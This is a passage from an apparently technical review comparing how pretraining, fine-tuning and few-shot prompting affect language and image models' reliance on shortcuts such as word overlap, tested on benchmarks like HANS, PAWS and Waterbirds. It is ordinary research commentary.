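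HANS examples come from 30 templates, so a model trained on a few examples of each has little left to learn. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex syntax. One PAWS pair consists of "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the same question with "poor" and "rich" swapped. If thousands of examples are barely enough to learn these distinctions, 247 are unlikely to be. The benefit of pretraining therefore depends on how difficult the intended rule is and how many counterexamples the dataset contains.

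When Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, its PAWS accuracy rose from 36.1% to 45.9%, with no loss on QQP. Leaving out the HANS examples lowered PAWS accuracy by only 0.6 points. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP lowered it by 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 for removing 228 random pairs. The additional datasets therefore helped mainly by letting the model learn more from the counterexamples in QQP. On HANS, a similar mixture raised BERT-base's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% but did not improve RoBERTa's.

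### Counterexamples take longer to learn

Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs (passes through the training data), but Tu and colleagues fine-tuned it for 20. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. With shorter training, McCoy and colleagues' BERT-base had reached only 53.8% on HANS, so most of the benefit of pretraining appeared late in fine-tuning. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) likewise reports that fine-tuning BERT-base for more than ten epochs significantly improves its HANS results.

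A network can get counterexamples right in training by memorising them, as Sagawa and colleagues' image classifiers did. Here, accuracy also rose on held-out MNLI counterexamples, so memorisation was not the whole explanation. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off would miss this improvement, and the usual test set would not reveal it.

### Natural shifts and the evidence that GPT-3's authors cited

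Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, studied ordinary changes in topic, style and vocabulary. They trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, for example training on long film reviews by the public and testing on short ones by critics. They compared BERT-type transformers with older networks that used pretrained representations only for individual words.

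The pretrained transformers lost much less accuracy than the older networks. After training on the public's reviews, one older network's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 63.7% when it was tested on the critics' reviews, while RoBERTa's fell from 94.3% to 91.0%. The amount of pretraining text can't be the whole reason, because BERT learned from roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while GloVe, one of the sets of word representations used in the older networks, learned from about 840 billion.

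These tests provide weaker evidence about shortcuts than the HANS results do. A BERT-base model trained on MNLI pairs from telephone conversations scored 81.4% on that genre, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. But crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for all three genres under the same procedure, so clues such as negation probably predict the label in each, and a model that relied on them would keep its accuracy too. The comparison also changes the architecture along with the pretraining. Tu and colleagues avoided this problem by training BERT itself from random weights.

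Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and its variant ALBERT lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones when the test data differed from the training data. In one experiment, they trained models on news headlines to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, then tested them on other news sentences. BERT-base's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.87 on headlines to 0.70 on the other sentences, and BERT-large's fell from 0.88 to 0.64. RoBERTa did better than BERT-large, which they attributed partly to its larger and more varied pretraining data.

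Brown and colleagues cited the result on size in their case against fine-tuning on narrow data, and they reported it accurately. It shows that size alone doesn't guarantee robustness, but not that larger models exploit more shortcuts. To show that, larger models would have to do consistently worse on the new texts, and BERT-large often did as well as BERT-base or better. The GPT-3 paper's introduction doesn't mention the study's main finding, that pretraining made fine-tuned models more robust.

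Tu and colleagues' results on size look different, since BERT-large beat BERT-base on HANS by 8.9 points, with a smaller gap. This is probably because HANS isolates a pattern to which MNLI contains counterexamples, and larger models seem to learn more from them. A change from headlines to other news sentences, by contrast, involves many differences at once.

The benefit of pretraining also depends on the quality of the data. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found pretrained transformers less robust than older models when some of the data was noisy. Noise could matter where counterexamples are few, although it is a different problem from a shortcut.

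### Image models: more pretraining data, and better features

Researchers can vary the amount of pretraining more easily in image experiments. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst.

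Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers of three sizes. After pretraining on 1.3 million images, the models reached worst-group accuracies of 41.8%, 46.7% and 44.6%, from smallest to largest. After pretraining on 12.8 million images, they reached 71.7%, 85.5% and 89.3%. Larger models did clearly better only with the larger pretraining set. The same was true of convolutional networks, an older type of image network. As in the MNLI experiment, the advantage shrank when the researchers removed counterexamples, in this case the waterbirds on land.

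The contrast may exaggerate the general benefit of pretraining, because the larger image collection has many of the Waterbirds species among its categories. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a large network pretrained on that collection and trained only its last layer, on images with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. It reached 94.0% worst-group accuracy. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 94.3%, so the pretrained network already represented nearly everything it needed.

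Izmailov and colleagues used this procedure to separate two possible causes of failure. A network may fail to represent the relevant feature, or it may represent the feature but give it too little weight in its last layer. Retraining the last layer on balanced data corrects the weighting, so any remaining errors point mostly to poor representation.

They also applied it to MNLI, where they studied the link between negation words and the contradiction label. The groups in which that shortcut fails make up about 1.7% of their training set, far more than the counterexamples to word overlap. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after they retrained the last layer.

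| Model | Average accuracy | Worst group | Worst group, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 59.1% | 26.0% | 45.4% |
| BERT-base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT-large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-large (a later model) | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

Pretraining raises accuracy in the worst group by 40 points, and retraining the last layer doesn't close the gap. The network without pretraining evidently learned little about entailment, so relying too heavily on negation was not its only problem.

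Pretraining made entailment easier to learn, but the model still had to learn it from MNLI. When Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of a BERT-base that had not been fine-tuned on MNLI, its accuracy in the worst group was 37.4%, little better than guessing among three labels.

Whether a model was pretrained mattered more than how it was pretrained. For one standard image network, pretraining with labelled images worked best, but three methods that don't use labels came close. For BERT-base, pretraining on multilingual Wikipedia instead of English text lowered worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 66.1% to 62.1%. Scaling alone was not enough to mitigate bias in image models, according to *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), an audit of 194 models trained on images and text.

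### Does pretraining help only with extrapolation?

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proposed as a rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate but not overcome biases in its training data. Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs using daytime photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. It may fail on photographs taken at night, which are absent from its training data, and on outdoor cats, which are present but rare. According to the rule, pretraining can help with the night photographs but not with the bias that makes the model misjudge outdoor cats.

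They proved a version of this for logistic regression, which classifies an input by a weighted sum of its features. If the training inputs don't vary in every possible direction, training ends with the weights

ŵ = w* + u.

Here w* depends only on the training data, and u is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every training input. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so it can't change u. For inputs like those in the training data, u adds nothing to the weighted sum. Pretraining changes only the starting weights, so it doesn't affect the model's output on those inputs, but it can affect the output on inputs with new features, such as darkness.

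The proof assumes that training reaches the minimum of a loss with only one solution for familiar inputs. A large neural network can fit the same training data in many ways, so its starting weights may also affect how it treats familiar kinds of inputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether the rule applies to such networks.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared each pretrained model with models trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on ordinary items. The pretrained model's extra accuracy on the altered test set is its "effective robustness". Unlike with the robustness gap, a model can't improve its score on this measure by doing badly on ordinary items. They altered ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers on it. Pretraining helped substantially when the test images were upside down or had a tint absent from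 training, but it hardly helped when half of the training images had a tint that matched their category and the test images did not.

Pretraining helped only when they raised the share of matching tints to 90%, perhaps because images with other tints had become so rare that learning from them resembled extrapolation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think that Tu and colleagues' results have the same explanation, since counterexamples are rare in MNLI too. This is compatible with Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining does not enable extrapolation, because they meant extrapolation to patterns that the task data lacks entirely, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues include generalising from a handful of examples.

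The experiments so far suggest that pretraining protects against a shortcut mainly when counterexamples exist but are rare. Pretrained models also followed the shortcut when there were too few counterexamples. When counterexamples were common, for example with half of the images randomly tinted, models trained from scratch did about as well as pretrained models of similar accuracy. The claim that pretraining cannot fix biases in the task data is therefore too strong for language models, although even RoBERTa-large got almost a quarter of the HANS examples wrong.

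CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, doesn't fit this pattern well. Only 2% of the men in it are blond, yet a pretrained model fine-tuned on it was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. Hair colour may be so easy to recognise that pretraining helps little.

In this case, changing the fine-tuning data worked much better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited photographs of women to change only the hair colour, so that each person appeared once as blond and once as not. Fine-tuning on just 64 of these images gave an accurate model that was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Although the images showed only women, the model also generalised to men better than models trained from scratch on such images, which needed many more of them to reach a similar accuracy. Pretraining therefore reduced the amount of unbiased data needed, but it did not prevent the model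 from learning the bias in CelebA when fine-tuned on the full dataset.

### Tests on larger language models in 2025 and 2026

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model about twenty times the size of BERT-large, on MNLI and then on machine-written examples. In one version of these examples, every entailed pair followed the overlap rule and no other pair did. As the model trained on this version, its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs with full overlap fell towards zero.

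This agrees with the removal experiment, but the test is harsher. Tu and colleagues' data still contained many entailed pairs without full overlap, whereas here overlap predicted entailment perfectly. Machine-written examples without this deliberate bias did not consistently lower HANS accuracy, though original MNLI examples usually led to higher accuracy. Zhang and Pavlick didn't train a Llama model from scratch, so their results show that a larger pretrained model still depends on its task data, but not how much it gained from pretraining.

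Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples that all fit two rules. Given 8 and 12, for example, the answer was 10, which the model could get by adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second. On new items where the rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5, it followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. A developer who wanted the model to learn one of the rules would have to state it or add examples that distinguish the two.

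More counterexamples don't guarantee success either. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to diagnose synthetic medical cases, some of which included a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right in 70% of those cases and wrong in the rest. The fine-tuned model diagnosed 65.8% of new cases correctly without a suggestion, but only 37.0% when the case included a misleading one. The experiment compared fine-tuning methods, so it doesn't show how readily the model followed such suggestions before fine-tuning. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of the correlation from 10% to 90% across several artificial tasks and three training methods. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%.

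## Is prompted GPT-3 more robust, and is prompting the reason?

The GPT-3 paper (Brown et al., 2020) offers little evidence that prompting keeps a model from using shortcuts. With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds of ANLI, where random guessing scores 33%. Each round has 1,000 to 1,200 test items, so only the third score is clearly better than guessing. GPT-3 even had an advantage over BERT and RoBERTa, because the people who wrote the items were trying to fool those models.

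The low scores don't show that GPT-3 relied on shortcuts either, since many ANLI items require outside knowledge or arithmetic. To find out whether prompting helps, researchers need a task the model can do and a test set that isolates a known shortcut.

### Megatron-Turing NLG on HANS

HANS meets the second condition. In 2022, the developers of the 530-billion-parameter model Megatron-Turing NLG tested it on HANS with few-shot prompts. They took the examples from HANS itself, but in their main experiment they never used examples with the same grammatical construction as the test item. With two examples, the model scored 70.2%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, never did significantly better than 50%, however many examples it received.

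The two models differ in more than size, but the developers also tested Megatron-Turing NLG at several points during its pretraining. Its accuracy on HANS rose as it processed more text. Its size was constant, so the improvement came from more pretraining.

The errors are harder to interpret. Without examples, the model was strongly biased toward one of the two answers, "True" and "False", and on average assigned the two together only 70% of the probability. Two examples raised that share to 100% and weakened the bias. Accuracy rose to 73% when both examples were entailed pairs, and to 78.6% when the developers added more examples and shifted the threshold between the two answers. On HANS, a general bias toward "True" produces the same answers as the overlap shortcut, because every hypothesis consists of words from the premise. Some of the errors may therefore have had little to do with overlap.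 The developers still concluded that the model relied on overlap by default, and that getting correct answers from it took special effort.

Tu and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MNLI, had reached 77.1% on HANS with no HANS examples and about 1/1,500 as many parameters as Megatron-Turing NLG. The prompted model thus did about as well as a far smaller fine-tuned one. Its developers did not also fine-tune Megatron-Turing NLG, so their experiment can't show what prompting contributed.

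### A smaller gap on HANS, but no higher score

In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) put 16 randomly chosen MNLI training examples in the prompt and tested the model on HANS, then did the same with QQP and PAWS. Their main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which they chose because it was the most accurate in preliminary tests. They compared it with BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the full datasets. The scores for these two fine-tuned models are the same as in Tu and colleagues' study.

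| Model | MNLI | HANS | Gap | QQP | PAWS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 86.2% | 71.4% | 14.8 | 91.3% | 40.1% | 51.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 77.1% | 12.0 | 89.0% | 39.5% | 49.5 |
| code-davinci-002, prompted | 77.6% | 75.3% | 2.3 | 83.5% | 73.7% | 9.8 |

The prompted model's robustness gap on HANS is almost ten points smaller than RoBERTa-large's, but only because it scored 11.5 points lower on MNLI. It got slightly fewer HANS items right, so it was no better a choice for someone who needed correct answers on HANS-like sentences.

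The result can also be read more favourably, because the prompted model did better on HANS than one would expect from its MNLI accuracy. Fine-tuned models with MNLI accuracy this low usually do much worse on HANS than it did. Tu and colleagues' BERT-base, for example, did better than the prompted model on MNLI but almost 13 points worse on HANS.

But that advantage may have little to do with shortcuts. MNLI requires a model to separate neutral hypotheses from contradictions, and the boundary depends partly on annotators' conventions. A model learns these conventions when it is fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples, but it can hardly learn them from 16 examples in a prompt. HANS merges the two labels into one, so a model that often confuses them will lose points on MNLI but not on HANS, and its robustness gap will shrink.

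Si and colleagues also scored the entailed and non-entailed halves separately for each of the three kinds of HANS items.

| How the hypothesis is built | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| It rearranges words from the premise | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| It copies a continuous stretch of the premise | 84.0% | 53.7% |
| It copies a complete clause | 87.2% | 42.2% |

The model showed no sign of using the overlap shortcut on rearranged words, and even did better where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. But on copied clauses, it wrongly answered "entailment" more often than not. The average of 75.3% doesn't show that scores ranged from almost perfect to below chance.

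Prompted GPT-3 and fine-tuned models both do better on rearranged words than on copied stretches. Counting entailed and non-entailed pairs together, the prompted model averaged about 92% on rearranged words and 69% on copied stretches, four to five points above RoBERTa-base in each case. Tu and colleagues attributed the pattern in fine-tuned models to MNLI, where most of the counterexamples rearrange words. This can't explain the prompted model's scores, because a prompt with 16 MNLI examples will rarely contain a counterexample. Rearranged sentences may simply be easier for a model that has learned in pretraining to tell who did what to whom. If so, the pattern in fine-tuned models is weaker evidence than it first appeared that they learned from MNLI's counterexamples, although Tu and colleagues' removal experiment still supports that explanation.

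Si and colleagues suspected that the remaining bias came from pretraining. Whatever its source, keeping the weights fixed did not remove it.

### A clearer advantage on PAWS and edited test items

On PAWS, the prompted model got 73.7% of items right, compared with about 40% for the fine-tuned models. This is the study's strongest result for prompting, but a model that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, or 71.8% on the version that Mosbach and colleagues later used. The prompted model evidently did not follow the overlap shortcut, which would have given it about 30%. However, its score does not show that it could tell which word swaps change the meaning. Separate scores for paraphrases and non-paraphrases would help, but Si and colleagues report only the total.

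With four QQP examples in the prompt instead of 16, the model reached 80.5% on PAWS, well above the accuracy of giving either answer every time. Using 16 examples raised its QQP accuracy from 78.2% to 83.5% but lowered its PAWS accuracy by almost seven points. We would expect this from Brown and colleagues' argument if the model picks up some of QQP's bias from the prompt. But each prompt length has only one score, and a different choice of examples might have produced a different trend.

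In other tests, the prompted model started with about the same accuracy as the fine-tuned models, so its smaller drop in accuracy is easier to interpret. One test used film reviews that experts had edited just enough to reverse their sentiment. A fine-tuned BERT fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, while the prompted model fell from 94.1% to 93.6%. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, a fine-tuned RoBERTa fell from 86.1% to 71.1% and the prompted model from 85.5% to 80.0%.

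The advantage was less consistent on AdvGLUE, a collection of test items altered automatically and then filtered by people. The prompted model averaged 69.3% across five tasks, compared with 62.1% for DeBERTa, the best of the fine-tuned models. On the MNLI portion, however, the prompted model scored 56.4% and DeBERTa 55.5%.

Si and colleagues gave the model examples from one group of question-answering datasets and tested it on six others. Its F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, was 77.2. The score was the same when the examples came from the test datasets instead. They suggested that the examples mostly show the model what the task is. A model that uses examples this way has little opportunity to learn their accidental patterns, but it also can't use them to correct a shortcut from pretraining.

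### A prompted model with 175 billion parameters failed on PAWS

The evidence so far reasonably suggests that a prompted OpenAI model was more robust in 2022 than fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa. It doesn't show that prompting was the reason, because the models also differed in size and pretraining. Si and colleagues repeated the PAWS test with two other OpenAI models, and the results make prompting a less likely explanation.

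| Model | Method | QQP | PAWS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (354 million parameters) | fine-tuned | 89.0% | 39.5% | 49.5 |
| code-davinci-002 (size not given) | 16 examples in prompt | 83.5% | 73.7% | 9.8 |
| text-davinci-001 (175 billion) | 16 examples in prompt | 72.4% | 42.4% | 30.0 |
| text-curie-001 (6.7 billion) | 16 examples in prompt | 40.1% | 32.1% | 8.0 |

Text-davinci-001, which has as many parameters as the GPT-3 of 2020, scored 42.4% on PAWS when given the same number of examples as code-davinci-002. This was only three points more than RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned model about one five-hundredth of its size, and 31 points less than code-davinci-002. Switching between two prompted OpenAI models thus made a much larger difference than changing both the method and the size.

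A large number of parameters and a few-shot prompt are therefore not enough to prevent reliance on word overlap. The experiment doesn't identify what else about code-davinci-002 helped. Si and colleagues don't report the model's size, so size could still be part of the explanation. Its training data may also have differed considerably, since it is also known as Codex, a name OpenAI used for models trained on program code. The two models may also have received different training after pretraining, for instance on instructions or on people's ratings of answers. Such training could make a model follow the question more closely, or familiarise it with tasks similar to paraphrase detection.

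Text-curie-001 has the smallest gap in the table only because it failed on QQP as well. On both datasets, its score was about what a model would get by almost always answering "paraphrase".

Si and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether their main model's small gap came from prompting, training data, the training objective or the architecture. They also found that an unbalanced prompt could itself bias the answers. They compared the OpenAI models with one another only on PAWS, and text-davinci-001 might have done better on HANS, where even small fine-tuned models do fairly well.

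### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

In 2023, Mosbach and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models. They used seven sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta that resemble GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They prompted each model with 16 examples and, separately, fine-tuned it on 16 examples. Both versions answered "Yes" or "No", depending on which the model gave a higher probability as the next word. To allow for luck in the choice of examples, they repeated each experiment with ten random samples.

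For NLI, they drew the examples from either MNLI, without its neutral pairs, or RTE, an older and smaller dataset with two labels. They tested the models on HANS and concluded that fine-tuned models can be at least as robust as prompted models of the same size. Comparing models of different sizes would have given the opposite impression, because prompted OPT-30B did better on HANS than the smallest fine-tuned OPT models.

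The lead of fine-tuning over prompting depended on which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during fine-tuning) Mosbach and colleagues tested. They selected checkpoints in two ways, by accuracy on ordinary items and by accuracy on HANS itself. The table gives the lead on HANS in percentage points, for models of the same size. A negative number means that prompting did better.

| Model | RTE examples, checkpoint chosen on ordinary items | RTE examples, chosen on HANS | MNLI examples, chosen on ordinary items | MNLI examples, chosen on HANS |
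|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| OPT-13B | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-30B | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Fine-tuning's large leads over prompting at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters are little evidence about which method makes shortcuts more likely, because the prompted models scored close to 50% on HANS, which is chance. The leads do show that a medium-sized model can perform better with fine-tuning than with prompting. Below 6.7 billion parameters, both methods mostly scored near chance when checkpoints were selected using ordinary items.

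Prompting worked better with OPT-30B, and the two methods were about equal on HANS unless checkpoints were chosen by their HANS results. Choosing them that way favors fine-tuning, and developers can't do it if they don't know which shortcut to look for. On ordinary MNLI items, the fine-tuned OPT-30B was already six points less accurate than the prompted one, and choosing checkpoints on HANS widened the difference to ten points. The paper's conclusion that OPT-30B does better with fine-tuning on both ordinary and challenge items therefore doesn't hold for MNLI.

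Mosbach and colleagues recognised that using all of HANS to choose a checkpoint was unrealistic, so they tested whether fewer items would be enough. Ranking OPT-13B checkpoints on 50 random items gave almost the same order as the full set, with a correlation of 0.99. Someone who already suspects the overlap shortcut could collect 50 items, but could also use them to help choose a prompt. When prompted with MNLI examples, OPT-30B averaged 56.7% on HANS across the ten samples and reached 72.3% with the best one.

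Their HANS test was also narrow. They used only the items that rearrange words from the premise, after preliminary experiments had shown similar trends for the other kinds. Code-davinci-002 did best on the rearranged items, and fine-tuned models need the least help with them. It is still unclear whether prompting or fine-tuning is better on items that copy a clause from the premise.

Their PAWS results were no more informative. The prompted OPT-30B averaged 49.8% on PAWS and 42.0% on QQP, where always giving the same answer would score 63.2%. Only ten of the 70 models they fine-tuned on QQP examples beat that baseline. The best evidence for prompting is therefore still code-davinci-002's 34-point advantage on PAWS, which no informative comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on the same model supports.

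### Sixteen examples are not a narrow dataset

The most important limit of the OPT experiment is its small amount of data. Brown and colleagues objected to fine-tuning on large, narrow datasets, but with 16 examples, a fine-tuned model has hardly more opportunity to learn an accidental pattern than a prompted one. The experiment shows that changing the weights doesn't by itself make a model follow shortcuts, but it doesn't show what happens when the training set is large enough to contain a statistically reliable artifact.

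Mosbach and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples to 128. The larger models improved on both HANS and ordinary items, while the smallest improved only on ordinary items. Utama and coworkers had earlier found that more examples made a 350-million-parameter RoBERTa rely more on the overlap shortcut. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. But 128 examples are only about one three-thousandth of MNLI.

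Neither method produced a robust model from 16 examples. On the rearranged-word items, the fine-tuned OPT-30B scored between about 57% and 67%, depending on the dataset and checkpoint. RoBERTa-base had scored 88.5% on this kind of item after fine-tuning on all of MNLI. Here, a large but flawed dataset was much more useful than a few examples, even for avoiding the shortcut.

Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another family of open models that differ only in size, to check that the result was not specific to OPT. When they chose checkpoints by performance on ordinary items, fine-tuning was level with prompting at 2.8 billion parameters and ahead by eight points at 6.9 billion and six at 12 billion. They didn't test larger models, and they did not use GPT-3 because OpenAI had not disclosed how its fine-tuning service worked.

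### Question answering: relative and absolute robustness

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found more favourable results for prompting in a larger study, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Their reference dataset was SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then tested the models on 15 other question-answering datasets, whose sources included news articles, Amazon reviews and school textbooks.

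They measured effective robustness, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues later did, but with fully fine-tuned models as the baseline. They fitted a trend to those models that predicts the average score on the 15 datasets from the score on SQuAD. Prompted models, both zero-shot and few-shot, were well above this trend, so they could be expected to do better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score.

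A prompted model can be more robust in this sense without being more accurate on any dataset. The model with the best SQuAD score was fully fine-tuned. It beat the best few-shot model by more than ten points on SQuAD and roughly matched it on the other datasets. Fine-tuning had made it better at SQuAD without making it worse elsewhere. A zero-shot model has received no SQuAD training examples, so SQuAD is as unfamiliar to it as the other datasets, and similar scores across them are expected.

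Still, the result supports Brown and colleagues' warning about the benchmark scores of fine-tuned models, because a ten-point lead on SQuAD disappeared on other datasets.

Most of the study by Awadalla and colleagues compares different models, but one part comes closer to isolating the effect of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-type models on increasing numbers of SQuAD examples, and between 16 and 1,024 examples, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. This doesn't necessarily contradict the OPT result, where larger models improved on HANS with more data, because the two studies measured different things. If a model gains a lot on SQuAD and a little elsewhere, its effective robustness can fall while its accuracy improves everywhere.

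Robustness also depended on how the models were fine-tuned. Models that continued to produce the answer as text kept more of their robustness than models given a new output layer to mark the answer in the passage, especially after training on few examples. Replacing the output layer may therefore explain part of the loss of robustness that seems to come from fine-tuning itself. Changing only a small share of the weights made no clear difference, and neither did using larger BERT and GPT-2 models.

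These datasets differ from SQuAD in topic, style and type of question, and none isolates a shortcut. The study is therefore evidence about narrow specialisation in general. A prompted model could do well on all 15 datasets while relying on a cue they share.

### Controlled comparisons in 2025 and 2026

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared how models generalise from invented facts when fine-tuned on them and when given them in the prompt. They worked mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. One set of facts used nonsense words, in sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They tested whether the model preferred the correct reversal, that glon are less dangerous than femp, to the incorrect one.

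In-context learning usually generalised better than fine-tuning. The advantage was modest for the nonsense reversals and larger for syllogisms, in which the model had to combine two statements into a third. It was largest on a test from an earlier study that used descriptions of fictional celebrities. In one group of examples, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the title of a film she had directed. In a second group, some examples also gave the description first. The model had to choose the right name for descriptions from the first group. It was almost always right with all the facts in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

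The fine-tuned model seems to have learned a shortcut, using position in the sentence as a cue for the answer. During training, only names from the second group had followed a description, and the model kept choosing names it had seen in that position, regardless of the description. With the same examples in the prompt instead, the model did not take this shortcut.

The comparison by Lampinen and colleagues is some of the best evidence that the method itself can matter, although they did not set out to study spurious correlations. It concerns the recall of facts, which a model can look up if they are in its prompt. In NLI, the prompt doesn't contain the answer to a new item, so this advantage may not carry over. The comparison also covers a single model, and for the largest dataset they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt.

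When researchers had the model write out reversals and other inferences from the training facts and added these to the fine-tuning set, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the prompted one, and in many cases better. Fine-tuning's earlier weakness came at least partly from what the training examples left unstated, much as a dataset with too few counterexamples leaves open which of two rules a model should learn.

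Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on artificial languages instead of natural ones. The sentences of these languages are strings of symbols generated by a fixed grammar. They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and a model passed if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. Both methods used the same training strings, and each was compared at its best setting.

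Fine-tuning was better than prompting at recognising new strings from the same language, though prompting came close in a few models, such as Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Ghosh and colleagues then tested the models on languages in which they had changed one to five grammar rules. The two methods did about equally well on these languages, and both succeeded only with the one closest to the original.

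An artificial language ensures that the test wasn't in any model's training data, but it also removes most of the knowledge that might protect a pretrained model from a shortcut. On HANS, a model can use what it has learned from web text about who did what to whom, but it has learned nothing comparable about an invented grammar. Changing the rules doesn't test for shortcuts either, since even a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would have no basis for predicting the new rules.

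Ghosh and colleagues also compared which strings were easy or difficult for the models under each method. The results were more similar after a few examples and diverged as the models learned the language better. The parity that Mosbach and colleagues found for OPT with 16 examples may therefore not extend to fine-tuning on a full dataset.

Ghosh and colleagues also objected that Mosbach and colleagues' scores for the two methods are not comparable, because fine-tuning and prompting change a model's probabilities in different ways. This would be a problem if the scores compared raw probabilities, but Mosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label was more probable than the wrong one, which is close to the test Ghosh and colleagues recommend. When Ghosh and colleagues tested MNLI, fine-tuning did better than prompting on both the genres in the training data and new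 ones. However, they did not use HANS, and MNLI's genres probably share the same annotation artifacts.

### What the studies keep constant

There is good evidence that one prompted OpenAI model relied less on the overlap shortcut than fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models did on PAWS, but the evidence on HANS is mixed. The evidence that prompting was the reason is weak. On PAWS, results differed far more among prompted models than between text-davinci-001 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa. On HANS, prompting and fine-tuning worked about equally well in the largest model tested with both, unless researchers used HANS to choose the checkpoint. None of these studies compares a prompted large model with the same model fine-tuned on a full task dataset, using all of HANS and PAWS.

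| Study | Same model for both methods? | Same task examples for both methods? | Test for a known shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | No, the fine-tuned models were smaller | No | No, ANLI targets no single shortcut |
| Megatron-Turing NLG's developers | Prompting only | Prompting only, with examples from HANS | Yes, HANS |
| Si and colleagues | No, size and pretraining also differ | No, 16 examples against full datasets | Yes, HANS and PAWS |
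| Mosbach and colleagues | Yes, up to 30 billion parameters | Yes, 16 in the main comparison | Yes, one part of HANS; models near chance on PAWS |
| Awadalla and colleagues | For some GPT-type models only | No, the number varies | No, 15 other question-answering datasets |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Yes, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mostly, with fewer in the prompt for the largest dataset | No, inferences from invented facts |
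| Ghosh and colleagues | Yes, 18 models up to 13 billion parameters | Yes | No, artificial grammars and MNLI genres |

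## What happens when GPT-3 and later models are fine-tuned on flawed data?

Brown and colleagues never fine-tuned GPT-3, and at first few other researchers could. In November 2021 OpenAI opened its GPT-3 service to everyone, and Ryu and Nakajima used it to fine-tune a GPT-3 model on SNLI and ANLI. They chose Curie, a smaller version, because Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter version, was too expensive. Published figures for Curie's size range from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, so they tested a model less than a tenth the size of the one in the GPT-3 paper.

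Ryu and Nakajima first tried few-shot prompting, but could not get the model to answer with one of the three NLI labels, however many examples they put in the prompt. Brown and colleagues had avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers instead of letting the model write freely. Ryu and Nakajima call their few-shot tests inconclusive, so their study has no prompted model to compare with the fine-tuned ones.

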